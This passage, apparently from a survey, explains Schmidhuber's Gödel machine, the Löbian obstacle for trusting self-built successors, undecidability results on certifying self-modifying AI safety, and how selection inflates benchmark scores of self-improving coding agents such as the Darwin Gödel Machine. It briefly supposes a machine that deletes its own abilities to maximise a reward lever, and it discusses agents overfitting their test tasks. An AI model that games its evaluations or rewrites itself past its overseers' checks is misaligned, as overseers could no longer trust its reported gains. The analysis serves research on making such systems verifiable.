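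Some of Schmidhuber's summaries obscure this point. *The New AI*, a 2003 overview, describes the check as a comparison between stopping the proof searcher to run switchprog and continuing the search. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) writes that the proof must demonstrate the "uselessness of continuing the proof search" for even better rewrites. This is accurate for a rewrite that ends the search. But he also expects that in many cases the machine will keep its searcher and only speed up parts of it. The proof then shows only that continuing the search after the switch is better than continuing it without the switch.

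### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's main result about the design, the Global Optimality Theorem, has three premises.

1. The designers can express the utility function formally.
2. The axioms are consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove the target theorem for a harmful rewrite.
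3. The machine makes the change because it has proved the target theorem for the current switchprog.

The conclusion is that running this switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later.

The proof is short because nearly all of its content is already in the target theorem, which the machine has to prove anew for each rewrite. At t₁ the machine can either run the current switchprog or leave the switchbit at 0 and keep searching. The second option covers all the rewrites that the searcher could still produce, even if there are infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were better, the right side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left, and a machine with consistent axioms could not have proved that the left side is larger.

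Consistent axioms can still be false, so consistency alone does not guarantee that a rewrite has positive net utility in the real world. The axioms must also be true of the hardware and the environment. Suppose the coding agent has an axiom that every project it will meet is written in Python. It could then prove, without any error in the proof, that a Python-only search tool loses nothing, install it, and fail when a user brings a C++ project. Schmidhuber acknowledges part of this problem when he notes that all physical hardware makes errors. He suggests that a realistic version of the Gödel machine would treat its theorems as true only with a certain probability.

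A "globally optimal" rewrite is one that the machine can prove from its axioms to be better, by its own utility function, than the alternatives it would otherwise have reached. The new program may not be the best possible one. The result therefore depends on the initial searcher as well. Suppose a rewrite raises expected future reward from 50 to 60 but ends the search. If the searcher is so slow that it would find nothing else within the machine's lifetime, leaving p alone is worth 50, and the rewrite passes. If a faster searcher is sure to find another rewrite soon that brings the total to 95 after all costs, the first rewrite fails. Both machines act optimally in Schmidhuber's sense, though the slower one ends up with 60 and the faster one with 95.

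*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also distinguishes proving that a change is an improvement according to some utility function from proving that the agent can now solve problems it previously lacked the resources to solve. The target theorem concerns only improvement.

People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, since the target theorem appears to cover only the next one. He answered that the utility of switching already includes the consequences of every later rewrite that the switch makes possible. If the new version were likely to ruin itself in its next rewrite, the expected loss would lower the left side of the inequality. The machine therefore needs no separate proof about its ability to improve itself, or about its ability to improve that ability. Whether a machine can prove such things about a successor that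 also relies on proofs is a separate problem, and one of the limits of provability.

### Proving the sign without the size

The target theorem requires only a proof of which side of the inequality is larger, so the machine doesn't have to calculate u exactly, which would require a forecast of its entire life. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that makes a subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast. It may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the short time the rewrite takes to install, even if nobody can calculate how much it is worth.

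Suppose the subroutine takes 1,000 steps per call, the new version takes 500, and switchprog needs 10,000 steps to install it. After N calls, the machine has saved 500 × N − 10,000 steps, so the rewrite pays for itself after 20 calls. The proof then has three parts:

- The new subroutine always returns the same results as the old one. This follows from the hardware axioms and the text of the two programs.
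- The searcher will call the subroutine more than 20 times in the rest of its life. A lower bound on N is enough.
- Having more steps available increases expected reward. The machine doesn't have to know by how much.

Everything else about the future, such as which problems the solver will face, can stay unknown. The old and new machines would do the same things in the same order, but the new one would do them sooner.

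The method works because the rewrite's only drawback is the resources needed to install it. The coding agent's edit had both gains and losses, and the sign of its net utility depended on the value assigned to a solved bug. To prove the sign in such a case, the machine needs bounds on each gain and loss tight enough to show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

Schmidhuber also describes a rewrite that changes what the machine does in the world. In his example, the initial solver is AIXI(t,l), Marcus Hutter's very general method, which examines all proofs up to a chosen length L before it takes its first action. This set-up phase takes on the order of L × 2^L steps. For proofs of up to 50 bits, that is about 5.6 × 10^16 steps, or nearly two years at a billion steps per second. But in the machine's environment, the highest possible reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly. A simple set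 of axioms describing this environment allows a short proof that the machine should stop the set-up phase and start pressing.

To prove the target theorem for the faster subroutine, the machine mostly needs information about its own hardware and code. For the lever rewrite, it needs an axiom, or observations combined with axioms, implying that pressing the lever yields reward. The proof is short because the designers have supplied most of the answer. Without that information, the same rewrite would still be correct and available, but the machine could not prove the target theorem.

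In an environment like this, the machine may go on to delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if doing so lets it press faster. It would be less capable in almost every respect, yet the deletion would have positive net utility because no other ability could bring it any reward.

### Allowing rewrites with no gain

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem, with "≥" in place of ">". The machine may then rewrite itself as soon as it can prove that the rewrite will not make things worse. In the corresponding version of the Global Optimality Theorem, the utility of running the current switchprog is at least as high as that of waiting for an alternative.

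This makes some proofs easier. For the faster subroutine, the machine only has to show that the saved steps can do no harm, not that they will earn additional reward. With true axioms, the strict theorem rules out false adoption completely, while the relaxed theorem allows changes whose effect is exactly zero. But running switchprog takes time, so if time is worth anything to the machine, a rewrite that only renames some variables has slightly negative net utility and fails the relaxed theorem too.

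The relaxed version also drops Hibbard's condition that an agent changes only for a strict improvement. A machine using "≥" could replace its utility function if it can prove that doing so would not lower utility as measured by the old one.

Schmidhuber illustrates the relaxed theorem with an agent that wants to avoid hunger. At 8:00 p.m. its fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it will go hungry if it doesn't leave now. The agent can adopt a very limited rewrite that makes it set off and changes nothing else, so it can still choose its route on the way. Schmidhuber suggests that limited rewrites are often easier to prove useful than total ones. The reason is similar to the one for keeping the searcher. A small change leaves most later options open whether or not the agent makes it, so the proof only has to deal with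 what differs.

### Attempts to build one

The self-modifying programs that Schmidhuber and his colleagues ran in the 1990s used a weaker criterion than proof. Their success-story algorithm measured reward over the learner's life so far and undid modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that practical implementations of the Gödel machine "do not yet exist" and would probably require a careful choice of axioms and initial proof searcher.

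Five years later, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) gave the most detailed plan for building a Gödel machine. It identified three difficulties in the original specification: a sum over time steps is awkward for a program to compute, the target theorem doesn't spell out how the switchbit leads to switchprog, and it is unclear where the memory should store items such as μ, T and the reward function.

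Their solution is based on continuations. A continuation is an explicit description of what a program will do next, which may contain branches that the program hasn't decided yet. Utility becomes a function of a memory state s and a continuation c, and it no longer mentions T:

u(s, c) = E[ reward in state s + u(next state, next continuation) ]

The machine takes the first instruction in c, works out which states and continuations could follow, and applies the same formula to each. The calculation ends when no instructions are left. In the new target theorem, the continuation "wait until time t, then run switchprog" must have higher utility than "carry on with the solver and the searcher".

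Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also specify that the utility and reward functions always come from the present machine. The model of the environment comes from the future state being evaluated, because the machine will have learned more by then. This avoids some of the difficulty Hibbard saw in using present beliefs to judge better future ones, although the machine still has to predict now what it will learn.

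The machine can search for a proof under this specification in two ways. It can generate a candidate, for example with the optimisation techniques of modern compilers, and then run both continuations on a copy of its memory until the inequality is settled or time runs out. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms, as in the original design, and test whether any is a target theorem.

The 2011 paper refers to an "ongoing effort to build a full Gödel Machine". The work was still in progress two years later, according to *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2013). Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change itself, including the record of what it is currently doing. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program in Sleight had about 50 million opportunities per second to interrupt itself and inspect or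 change its code. He considered this part of the problem solved.

For the proofs, Steunebrink was still working out how to describe the system's rules of operation within a program that the system itself runs, and he thought he might meet theoretical obstacles. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally assume that what they reason about does not change, whereas a Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a running program that contains the prover. Asked about self-modification that stays stable over time, he said he was "not too optimistic" about writing an ultimate algorithm, starting it and waiting for results. He was also working on a different design, in which people would teach and test a growing system much as they do a child.

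No complete Gödel machine appears to have been built since. Despite their names, the recent Darwin Gödel Machine and Gödel Agent are not implementations of it, as they rely on measured performance instead of proof. Wu and colleagues replace the proof for each update with a statistical certificate, meaning test evidence strong enough to keep the chance of adopting a change that is not an improvement below a stated level.

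*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) stays closer to the original. It argues that a modified version of its scheme for self-improving language models is equivalent to the Gödel machine, so that the optimality guarantee carries over. The modified version adds, among other things, a set of axioms and a utility function as read-only data, whereas Schmidhuber's machine can rewrite both if it can prove that doing so is useful. In either design, someone has to supply the initial axioms, which for an agent built on a language model would have to describe how the model behaves.

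## Why useful changes can rarely be proved beneficial

A Gödel machine adopts a rewrite only after proving the target theorem, which compares switching with carrying on unchanged. Four problems limit this rule. A rewrite may be an improvement without this being provable from the machine's axioms. No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as required. A proof may exist but be too long to find. Finally, the axioms may be wrong about the world or about what people want, so that a valid proof supports a harmful change. The first two problems, which stem from Gödel's and Rice's theorems, are much better known, but long proofs and wrong axioms cause more trouble for a system like the coding agent.

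### Improvements that don't follow from the axioms

Gödel proved in 1931 that if a program can list a set of axioms, and the axioms are consistent and include basic arithmetic, then some true statements cannot be proved from them. His second incompleteness theorem shows that the consistency of the axioms is one such statement.

A rewrite can depend on a statement of this kind. Suppose designers promise a machine a reward larger than anything else it could earn for finding a contradiction in its own axioms, and the machine spends a tenth of its time looking. If the axioms are consistent, the search will never succeed, and deleting it would free that time for useful work. But proving that the deletion is an improvement would amount to proving that the axioms are consistent, so a machine with an unlimited lifetime could never justify it.

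Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful. He adds that one can construct "pathological" environments and utility functions in which it never proves a target theorem. He replies that if a rewrite's usefulness cannot be proved, "then humans cannot do much either".

This is correct about proof, but people adopt most improvements without proving that they help. If an engineer runs two versions of the coding agent on 1,000 new bugs and one fixes far more, the engineer has good reason to switch to it. A Gödel machine can act on the same results only if its axioms let it use them to prove a theorem about expected utility. People can also accept a new axiom because it seems true. Schmidhuber's machine can change its axioms too, but in his example it adds theorems it could already derive from the old ones. This shortens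 later proofs without making any new statement provable.

The contradiction search is contrived, and nothing suggests that ordinary edits to an agent often run into incompleteness. A more natural case is a machine trying to build a successor that also relies on proofs.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

A machine that builds a smarter version of itself can't check the new version's future actions one by one. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that a machine able to predict those actions in detail would already be as smart as its successor. The original machine has to reason in general terms instead, for example that its successor will only take actions after proving them good.

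Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Their work, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes a difficulty they call the Löbian obstacle, after the logician M. H. Löb.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) illustrates the obstacle with a simple agent. The agent has a default action, and a component that it doesn't fully trust suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the suggested action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. Suppose the component suggests rewriting the agent into a new version with the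 same design, the same axioms and an equally good default.

1. By reading the new version's code, the agent can prove that the new version will always take either its default action or an action with a valid proof from T that it is at least as good.
2. To conclude that the action really will be at least as good, the agent needs another premise, that whatever has a proof from T is true.
3. The agent can only use premises that it can prove from T. It would therefore have to prove from T that everything provable from T is true.
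4. One instance of this premise is "if 0 = 1 has a proof from T, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to saying that T is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, the agent can prove this from T only if T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem strengthens this result. For any statement S, if T implies "if S has a proof from T, then S is true", then T implies S. An agent can therefore prove such an assurance only for statements it can prove without that assurance. If the agent had the assurance for every action its successor might take, it could prove that no possible action is worse than the default.

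With ordinary axioms, such as those of standard set theory (ZFC), the agent therefore can't use this argument to justify the rewrite. Its designers can, because they believe that the theorems of ZFC are true, but the agent can't derive that belief from ZFC.

Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are reliable creates a worse problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits now, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed eventually, so waiting seems fine. The agent reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that relies on ZFC alone can't justify waiting, for the same reason that it can't justify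 good rewrites, so it presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Schmidhuber's machine faces the same obstacle. Without a rewrite, a proof-based machine stays in charge, and if its axioms were inconsistent, it could "prove" anything and might happen to approve the best possible action. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite, the machine would have to rule this out, which means proving its own axioms consistent. Schmidhuber claims that one proof covers all later rewrites, but this doesn't explain how the machine could obtain such a proof.

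The argument is strongest when the machine has to estimate the value of what it will do if left unmodified. It seems weaker against a rewrite that only makes a subroutine faster, because the machine can compare the two futures step by step. The new version would do everything the old version would have done, including anything caused by a contradiction, only sooner. This proof doesn't require assurance that later theorems are true, but it does require that the environment respond the same way when actions come earlier.

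Researchers have found several partial ways around the obstacle:

- **Weaker axioms at each rewrite.** Start with ZFC and call it T₀. T₁ adds the axiom that what follows from T₀ is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't use the argument again.
- **Trust in a restricted class of statements.** Fallenstein constructed an infinite series of axiom sets, all with only true theorems, in which each set supports trust in the next. This allows an unlimited number of rewrites, but only for statements such as "at every time t, the system has not yet destroyed the world", where a program can check the condition for each t. To express expected utility in this form, Fallenstein and Soares need rewards that a program can compute and weights that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Rewards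 after some point can then change the total by only a small, known amount. The agent has to care less and less about the distant future.
- **Probabilities instead of proofs.** *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a new approach to the problem by Paul Christiano. Fallenstein and Soares report that his system, which uses probabilities, suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

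In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the probabilistic approach. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketch first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. As Christiano's system shows, an agent that escapes Löb's theorem must also avoid trusting its successors too much.

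It is unclear how much these limits on proof matter in practice. MIRI considers it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. It studies proof-based agents because they are the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

### Questions about every possible program

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For instance, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible search tool, whether the tool returns the right definition for every source file. On the strictest reading, the theorem suggests that a machine could prove only trivial improvements.

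Schmidhuber replies that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem are irrelevant to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. An algorithm can indeed settle any question about finitely many cases by trying them all, but there can be too many cases for any computer to try. For example, a search tool that reads files of just 100 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 96, has about 10^198 possible inputs.

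His other, more useful reply is that a Gödel machine ignores any rewrite whose benefit it can't prove. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but the machine doesn't need one because it can leave some cases undecided. It can look for rewrites that are easy to verify, as programmers do when they want to prove something about their code. It still misses some good rewrites this way.

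Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which he represents as a computable rule that turns any program into its next version. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status as the current one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He concludes that even if we know a system is safe, no algorithm can certify that it will remain safe unless the system has stopped changing what it computes, and he considers such a system no longer general.

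The theorem is a straightforward application of Rice's result, but this conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it produces an answer for every input, and the modification rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. If we know that a program is safe, we also know that its next version won't be, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right for every such program. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program was safe to begin with, but the conclusion assumes we already know that.

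The theorem also depends on its assumption about the rule. If a machine's axioms are true and it changes itself only with a valid proof that the change preserves safety, it never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A result about all programs also doesn't prevent proofs about a particular one. Suppose a translation program adds a phrase to its dictionary every day, so it never stops changing what it computes. A short proof can still show that no future version will delete a file, because the daily edit only adds text to the dictionary. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a program with such restricted edits isn't general. His result would then mean only that no algorithm can certify every system that is free to change itself in any way, which is much weaker than the claim that safety and generality exclude each other.

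Gumbau Mezquita also anticipates the reply that agents have finite lives. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, so restricting attention to finite computers doesn't make universal certification possible. He agrees that an exhaustive search can settle questions about a particular machine with a known amount of memory, since it is one finite system, but objects that the search can be hopelessly long. Chess, for example, has about 10^44 positions.

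### Proofs too long to find

This practical objection applies to Schmidhuber's machine as well. He acknowledges that a machine with limited time and memory can use an improvement only if it can prove the benefit within those limits. His initial searcher could need decades to find even a short program that writes the right proof. When told that automated theorem proving is very hard, he answered that important results such as the four colour theorem already depended heavily on automated search, and that people face the same fundamental limits on finding proofs. But people can try a change without first proving that it will help.

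A language model can propose a likely proof instead of going through all the possibilities, and a small program can check it. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) bases a design for self-modifying software on this approach. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change together with evidence, and a checker accepts the change only if the evidence meets a fixed standard. Only the checker has to be trustworthy, because if a language model writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it and only computing time is lost.

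Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules can change while it is running. One proposed change lets a number act as an operation that multiplies by that number, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The proposal comes with a proof that every expression that already had a meaning keeps it, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker accepts this change but rejects another that would double every numerical result, because doubling would alter the results of existing programs and no valid proof could show that they stay the same.

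Better proof search finds a proof faster if one exists and is short enough to write down. It can't prove a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, and it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. In Amin's design, the checker can also change, but only if another checker one level up approves the change. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated self-reference as an open question.

### Changes that a machine can prove safe to make

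The proof about multiplication shows that the change doesn't damage existing programs, but not that anyone will ever want to write (2 3 4). For many provable changes, the proof shows only that something stays the same, and we need a separate assumption to conclude that the change is beneficial.

| Change | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A search tool returns the same text in fewer steps | Identical output at lower cost | Whether the saving is worth the cost of finding it |
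| A machine adds derived theorems to its axioms | The same statements remain provable | Whether later proofs will use them |
| An interpreter accepts expressions that used to fail | Existing programs give the same results | Whether anyone needs the new expressions |
| A coding agent loses write access outside the project | The agent can't alter other files | How many good fixes this prevents |
| A search tool returns shorter text | The text contains the right definition | How the language model will respond to it |

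For an agent built around a language model, the easiest change to prove beneficial is one that makes a tool faster without altering its output. The model receives the same text as before, so the probabilities of its possible responses stay the same, and the proof doesn't need a theory of how the model works. If the agent has a time limit, the proof must also cover the possibility that the agent now gets further within it.

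The coding agent's new search tool is useful because it changes what the model reads. A proof can establish that the tool returns the correct definition, but not that the model will fix more bugs after reading it. Most edits that raise an agent's scores, such as new prompts, different plans and shorter tool output, also change what the model reads.

### Axioms about the world and about what people want

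To prove that such an edit is beneficial, the machine needs axioms about how the model and the users behave. Schmidhuber doesn't consider uncertainty a fundamental difficulty, because the axioms can include probability theory. His machine could, for example, prove that whenever its memory and input have certain values, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 steps with a probability above 0.998. He points out that machine learning researchers regularly prove things about methods that operate in random environments.

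This shows that a machine can reason correctly about chance. It doesn't show where the right probabilities come from. Suppose the coding agent's new tool raises the success rate by 6 percentage points on Python projects and lowers it by 20 points on C++ projects. If a share c of the tasks are in C++, the average change in points is

6 × (1 − c) − 20 × c = 6 − 26c

The edit improves the average if C++ tasks make up less than about 23 per cent of the total. If the agent has an axiom that their share is at most 20 per cent, it can prove a gain of at least 0.8 points. If the true share is 30 per cent, the proof is still valid, but the agent gets worse by 1.8 points. Designers could avoid the false axiom by allowing any share from 0 to 100 per cent, but then the agent can't prove that the edit is an improvement. The example also assumes a 6-point gain on other tasks and a 20-point loss on C++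 tasks, and nobody could derive those figures from the code.

Schmidhuber mentions that probabilistic axioms avoid certain problems with consistency. If the machine has proved that an event will happen with a probability below 1, and the event doesn't happen, no contradiction follows. For the same reason, a wrong estimate of the C++ share may never produce a contradiction that would reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to measure which tasks users actually bring and compare the result with the axiom.

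The utility function is a further difficulty because it also enters the proof as an axiom. In *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar says that terms like "safe" can be defined only relative to the values of a system's users and beneficiaries. He thinks technical work can mostly avoid this question. That is reasonable when the aim is to prove that an agent meets a given specification, but establishing net utility also requires the specification to be right.

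The coding agent's edit that gained six solved bugs per hundred was a net loss when a solved bug was worth 20 dollars and a net gain when it was worth 50. A machine could validly prove the edit harmful if its axioms included the first price, or beneficial if they included the second. A better theorem prover would only find these proofs sooner. If proofs come to take so little computation that an agent can adopt a thousand rewrites a day, all thousand may depend on the same mistaken price.

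## Estimating utility with held-out tests

Without a proof, developers can compare the incumbent and the candidate on a sample of tasks. But a self-modifying agent usually picks its changes by their scores on that same sample, which makes the winning score too high. The excess can be larger than the improvement the developers want to measure.

### Four uses of test tasks

A held-out evaluation tests a candidate on tasks that were not used to produce or choose it. The same 60 bugs can be held out for one candidate but not for the next. If a language model reads the first candidate's results before writing the second, the bugs have been used to produce the second.

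Developers can use tasks in four ways:

| Use | What happens | What the score is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Producing changes | A model reads the records of runs on these tasks and proposes edits | Finding failures to fix |
| Choosing among changes | The system compares candidates on these tasks and keeps the best | Ranking candidates |
| Confirming the choice | The chosen candidate runs on fresh tasks, and the result decides adoption | Deciding about this candidate |
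| Final audit | After the last decision, the final version runs on tasks that nobody has used | Estimating how good the final version is |

The selection score is the result used to choose among candidates. A confirmation test is a fresh held-out test used to decide whether to adopt a candidate, which must be frozen before the test starts. If the developers edit the candidate after seeing the result, they have used the test to produce a change.

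When a candidate fails its confirmation test, the team resumes its search and tests another one later. Some versions pass partly by luck, so the confirmation scores of passing versions are somewhat too high on average. The team doesn't act on the result of an audit. An audit therefore avoids this bias, because luck in its result can't affect which version is chosen.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) divide the 164 small programming tasks in the HumanEval+ benchmark into three separate sets. They use 16 tasks to fit a formula that predicts from the text of an edit whether it will help, 48 to choose which versions to build on and which one to return, and the other 100 to score the returned version. With GPT-4o as the model, the returned version solved an average of 87.0 per cent of the 100 held-out tasks over twelve runs, compared with 81.2 per cent for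 the starting version. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the averages were 28.4 and 22.0 per cent on 145 held-out tasks. No choice within a run depended on the held-out tasks. However, all twelve runs appear to use the same held-out set, so averaging over runs doesn't remove the effect of which tasks happened to be in it.

A task can also influence a candidate before the search begins, because the language model may have been trained on it. Zhang and colleagues consider this likely for SWE-bench, which is widely used. They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, partly because it is less well known.

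### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the coding agent produces a hundred candidates, and none is better than the incumbent. Each truly solves 50 per cent of bugs, and each runs once on 60 test bugs. The standard error of a score, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The highest of a hundred independent scores lies about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so we should expect the top-scoring candidate to score about 50 + 2.5 × 6.5 = 66 per cent. A system that keeps this candidate would show a gain of 16 points although nothing has improved. On 60 new bugs, the same candidate would solve about 30.

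The next table gives the expected highest score for other numbers of tasks and candidates, assuming every candidate has a true success rate of 50 per cent.

| Tasks | Standard error | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 60% | 66% | 71% |
| 240 | 3.2 points | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| 960 | 1.6 points | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Four times as many tasks halve the excess. More candidates increase it, but slowly.

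This calculation assumes the largest possible effect of luck. In practice, some bugs are easy for every candidate and others are nearly impossible. If each candidate has an 80 per cent chance of fixing each bug in one half of the set and a 20 per cent chance for each bug in the other half, the standard error falls to 5.2 percentage points and the best of a hundred candidates should score about 63 per cent.

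Choosing the highest scorer still makes sense if the candidates really differ. Suppose their true success rates vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest scorer among a hundred candidates then scores about 68 per cent on 60 bugs, but its true rate is about 53 per cent. The search has found a real improvement of about 3 points, which the selection score overstates as about 18.

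A confirmation test on 240 fresh bugs would estimate the improvement correctly on average, but its standard error of 3.2 points is as large as the improvement itself. The test can therefore easily miss a small but real gain. If a team runs many such tests over the life of an agent, it also needs to control how many bad changes it accepts in total.

### How repeated use wears out a test

The damage is worse when a system uses each score to design the next candidate. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed this in 2015 for the public leaderboards of machine learning contests. Suppose a contestant answers a test of 400 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, submits 400 such answer sheets, and learns the score of each. The best sheet should score about 57 per cent. If the contestant then keeps the sheets that scored above half and answers each question by a majority vote among them, the combined sheet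 should score about 71 per cent. The contestant still knows nothing that would help with new questions, and would get 50 per cent on them. The combined sheet scores higher because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it.

A self-modifying agent can overfit to the test tasks without anyone intending it. An edit that happens to suit those tasks gets a high score and stays in the code, and later edits add to the overfitting.

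Two methods from 2015 slow this down by revealing less about the held-out tasks. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, in which a program controls access to the held-out data. The program compares each submitted candidate's average on the development data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program returns only the development figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out tasks. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. Each of these noisy answers counts against a fixed budget, and the team needs new data once the budget is used up.

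Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the contestant sees the previous best again. The contestant would then learn nothing new from nearly all of the coin-toss sheets. The Ladder's error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about eight times as many tasks. With only 60 tasks, the bound is too loose to be useful.

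Tasks also become less reliable as held-out tests when several teams share them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reuses the Darwin Gödel Machine's subset of 50 SWE-bench tasks, half from the software project Django and half from Sphinx. Darzi and colleagues list two other papers with results on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, with scores of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent. Reusing a subset makes comparison easier and saves money. But researchers are more likely to build on methods that did well on these tasks, so selection continues from paper to paper even if each team is careful.

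### What the published systems measured

The best-known experiments differ in whether they include any test that selection didn't touch.

| System | What drove selection | Change in that score | Tests that selection did not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Utility of the solutions that an improver produced | Rose with GPT-4, fell with weaker models | New instances of the puzzle |
| SICA | Score, cost and time on fixed tasks, including 50 from SWE-bench Verified | 17% to 53% on the SWE-bench tasks | None in the main run |
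| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | Score on up to 200 tasks | 20% to 50% | Polyglot |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot | Score on up to 50 tasks | 14% to 38% | The rest of Polyglot, and SWE-bench |
| AIDE² | Hidden grade on AI research tasks | 0.703 to 0.778 | Four other benchmarks |

In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues judged an improver by the utility of the programs it produced, assuming that a program good at improving other code is also likely to be good at improving itself. The tasks were small puzzles with exact scores, such as recovering a hidden rule from noisy bits. New instances of these puzzles are easy to generate for fresh tests. Later systems used real software bugs, which are much harder to replace, and reused the same ones.

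**SICA.** Robeyns and colleagues chose 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept them for all 15 rounds. They used these tasks, along with 50 contest-style programming problems and two benchmarks of their own, to decide which version would write the next one. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The reported 53 per cent is the highest of 16 scores. Averaging several versions avoids picking the luckiest one. The first five versions averaged 22 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks and the last five averaged 44, which suggests a typical gain of about 22 percentage points rather than 36. On the contest problems, the same averages rose from 61 to 67 per cent. All of these figures come from tasks whose results the agent could study while it edited itself.

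The choice of baseline matters too. In a second experiment, on difficult mathematics and science questions, the initial agent averaged 76 per cent and improved little. It passed many of these questions to the model o3-mini, which scores 87 and 79 per cent on the two benchmarks by itself. A modified agent could therefore improve on the initial agent and still do worse than the model alone.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al.) tested each new agent in stages to save money. Every agent first ran on 10 SWE-bench tasks, and those that could still edit code ran on 50 more. An agent that solved over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two then ran on another 140. An agent's score influenced how often the system chose it as the starting point for further edits. The model that proposed the edits also saw the official tests for tasks the agent had failed. The researchers inspected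 the edits by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised solutions.

The rise from 20 to 50 per cent comes from one run of 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Luck in selection can't explain most of it, because if 80 agents all truly solved 20 per cent of tasks, the best score on 60 tasks would be about 33 per cent. But the 50 per cent is the score used to select the best agent, so that agent's true rate is probably lower.

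The Polyglot experiment, in which o3-mini solved the tasks, shows how much lower a held-out score can be. The score on the 50 selection tasks rose from 14 to 38 per cent. After the search, Zhang and colleagues ran the first and best agents on all 225 benchmark tasks, and the agents scored 14.2 and 30.7 per cent. If the best agent again solved 19 of the 50 selection tasks, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 29 per cent. On that assumption, the gain was 24 points on the selection tasks and about 14 on the rest, so most of the improvement was real, but the selection score overstated it considerably.

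Three separate runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search seems to reach a high selection score reliably. But if these figures also come from the 50 selection tasks, all three are biased upward in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
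| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent writes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive, or at least some way of returning to an earlier version, clearly helped. The evidence that agents became better at editing themselves is weaker. The relevant difference on Polyglot is ten points, or five tasks out of 50, and every figure is the highest score from a search that could end differently if repeated. On SWE-bench, the full system cost about $22,000 to run, and removing either self-improvement or the archive reduced the cost to about $10,000.

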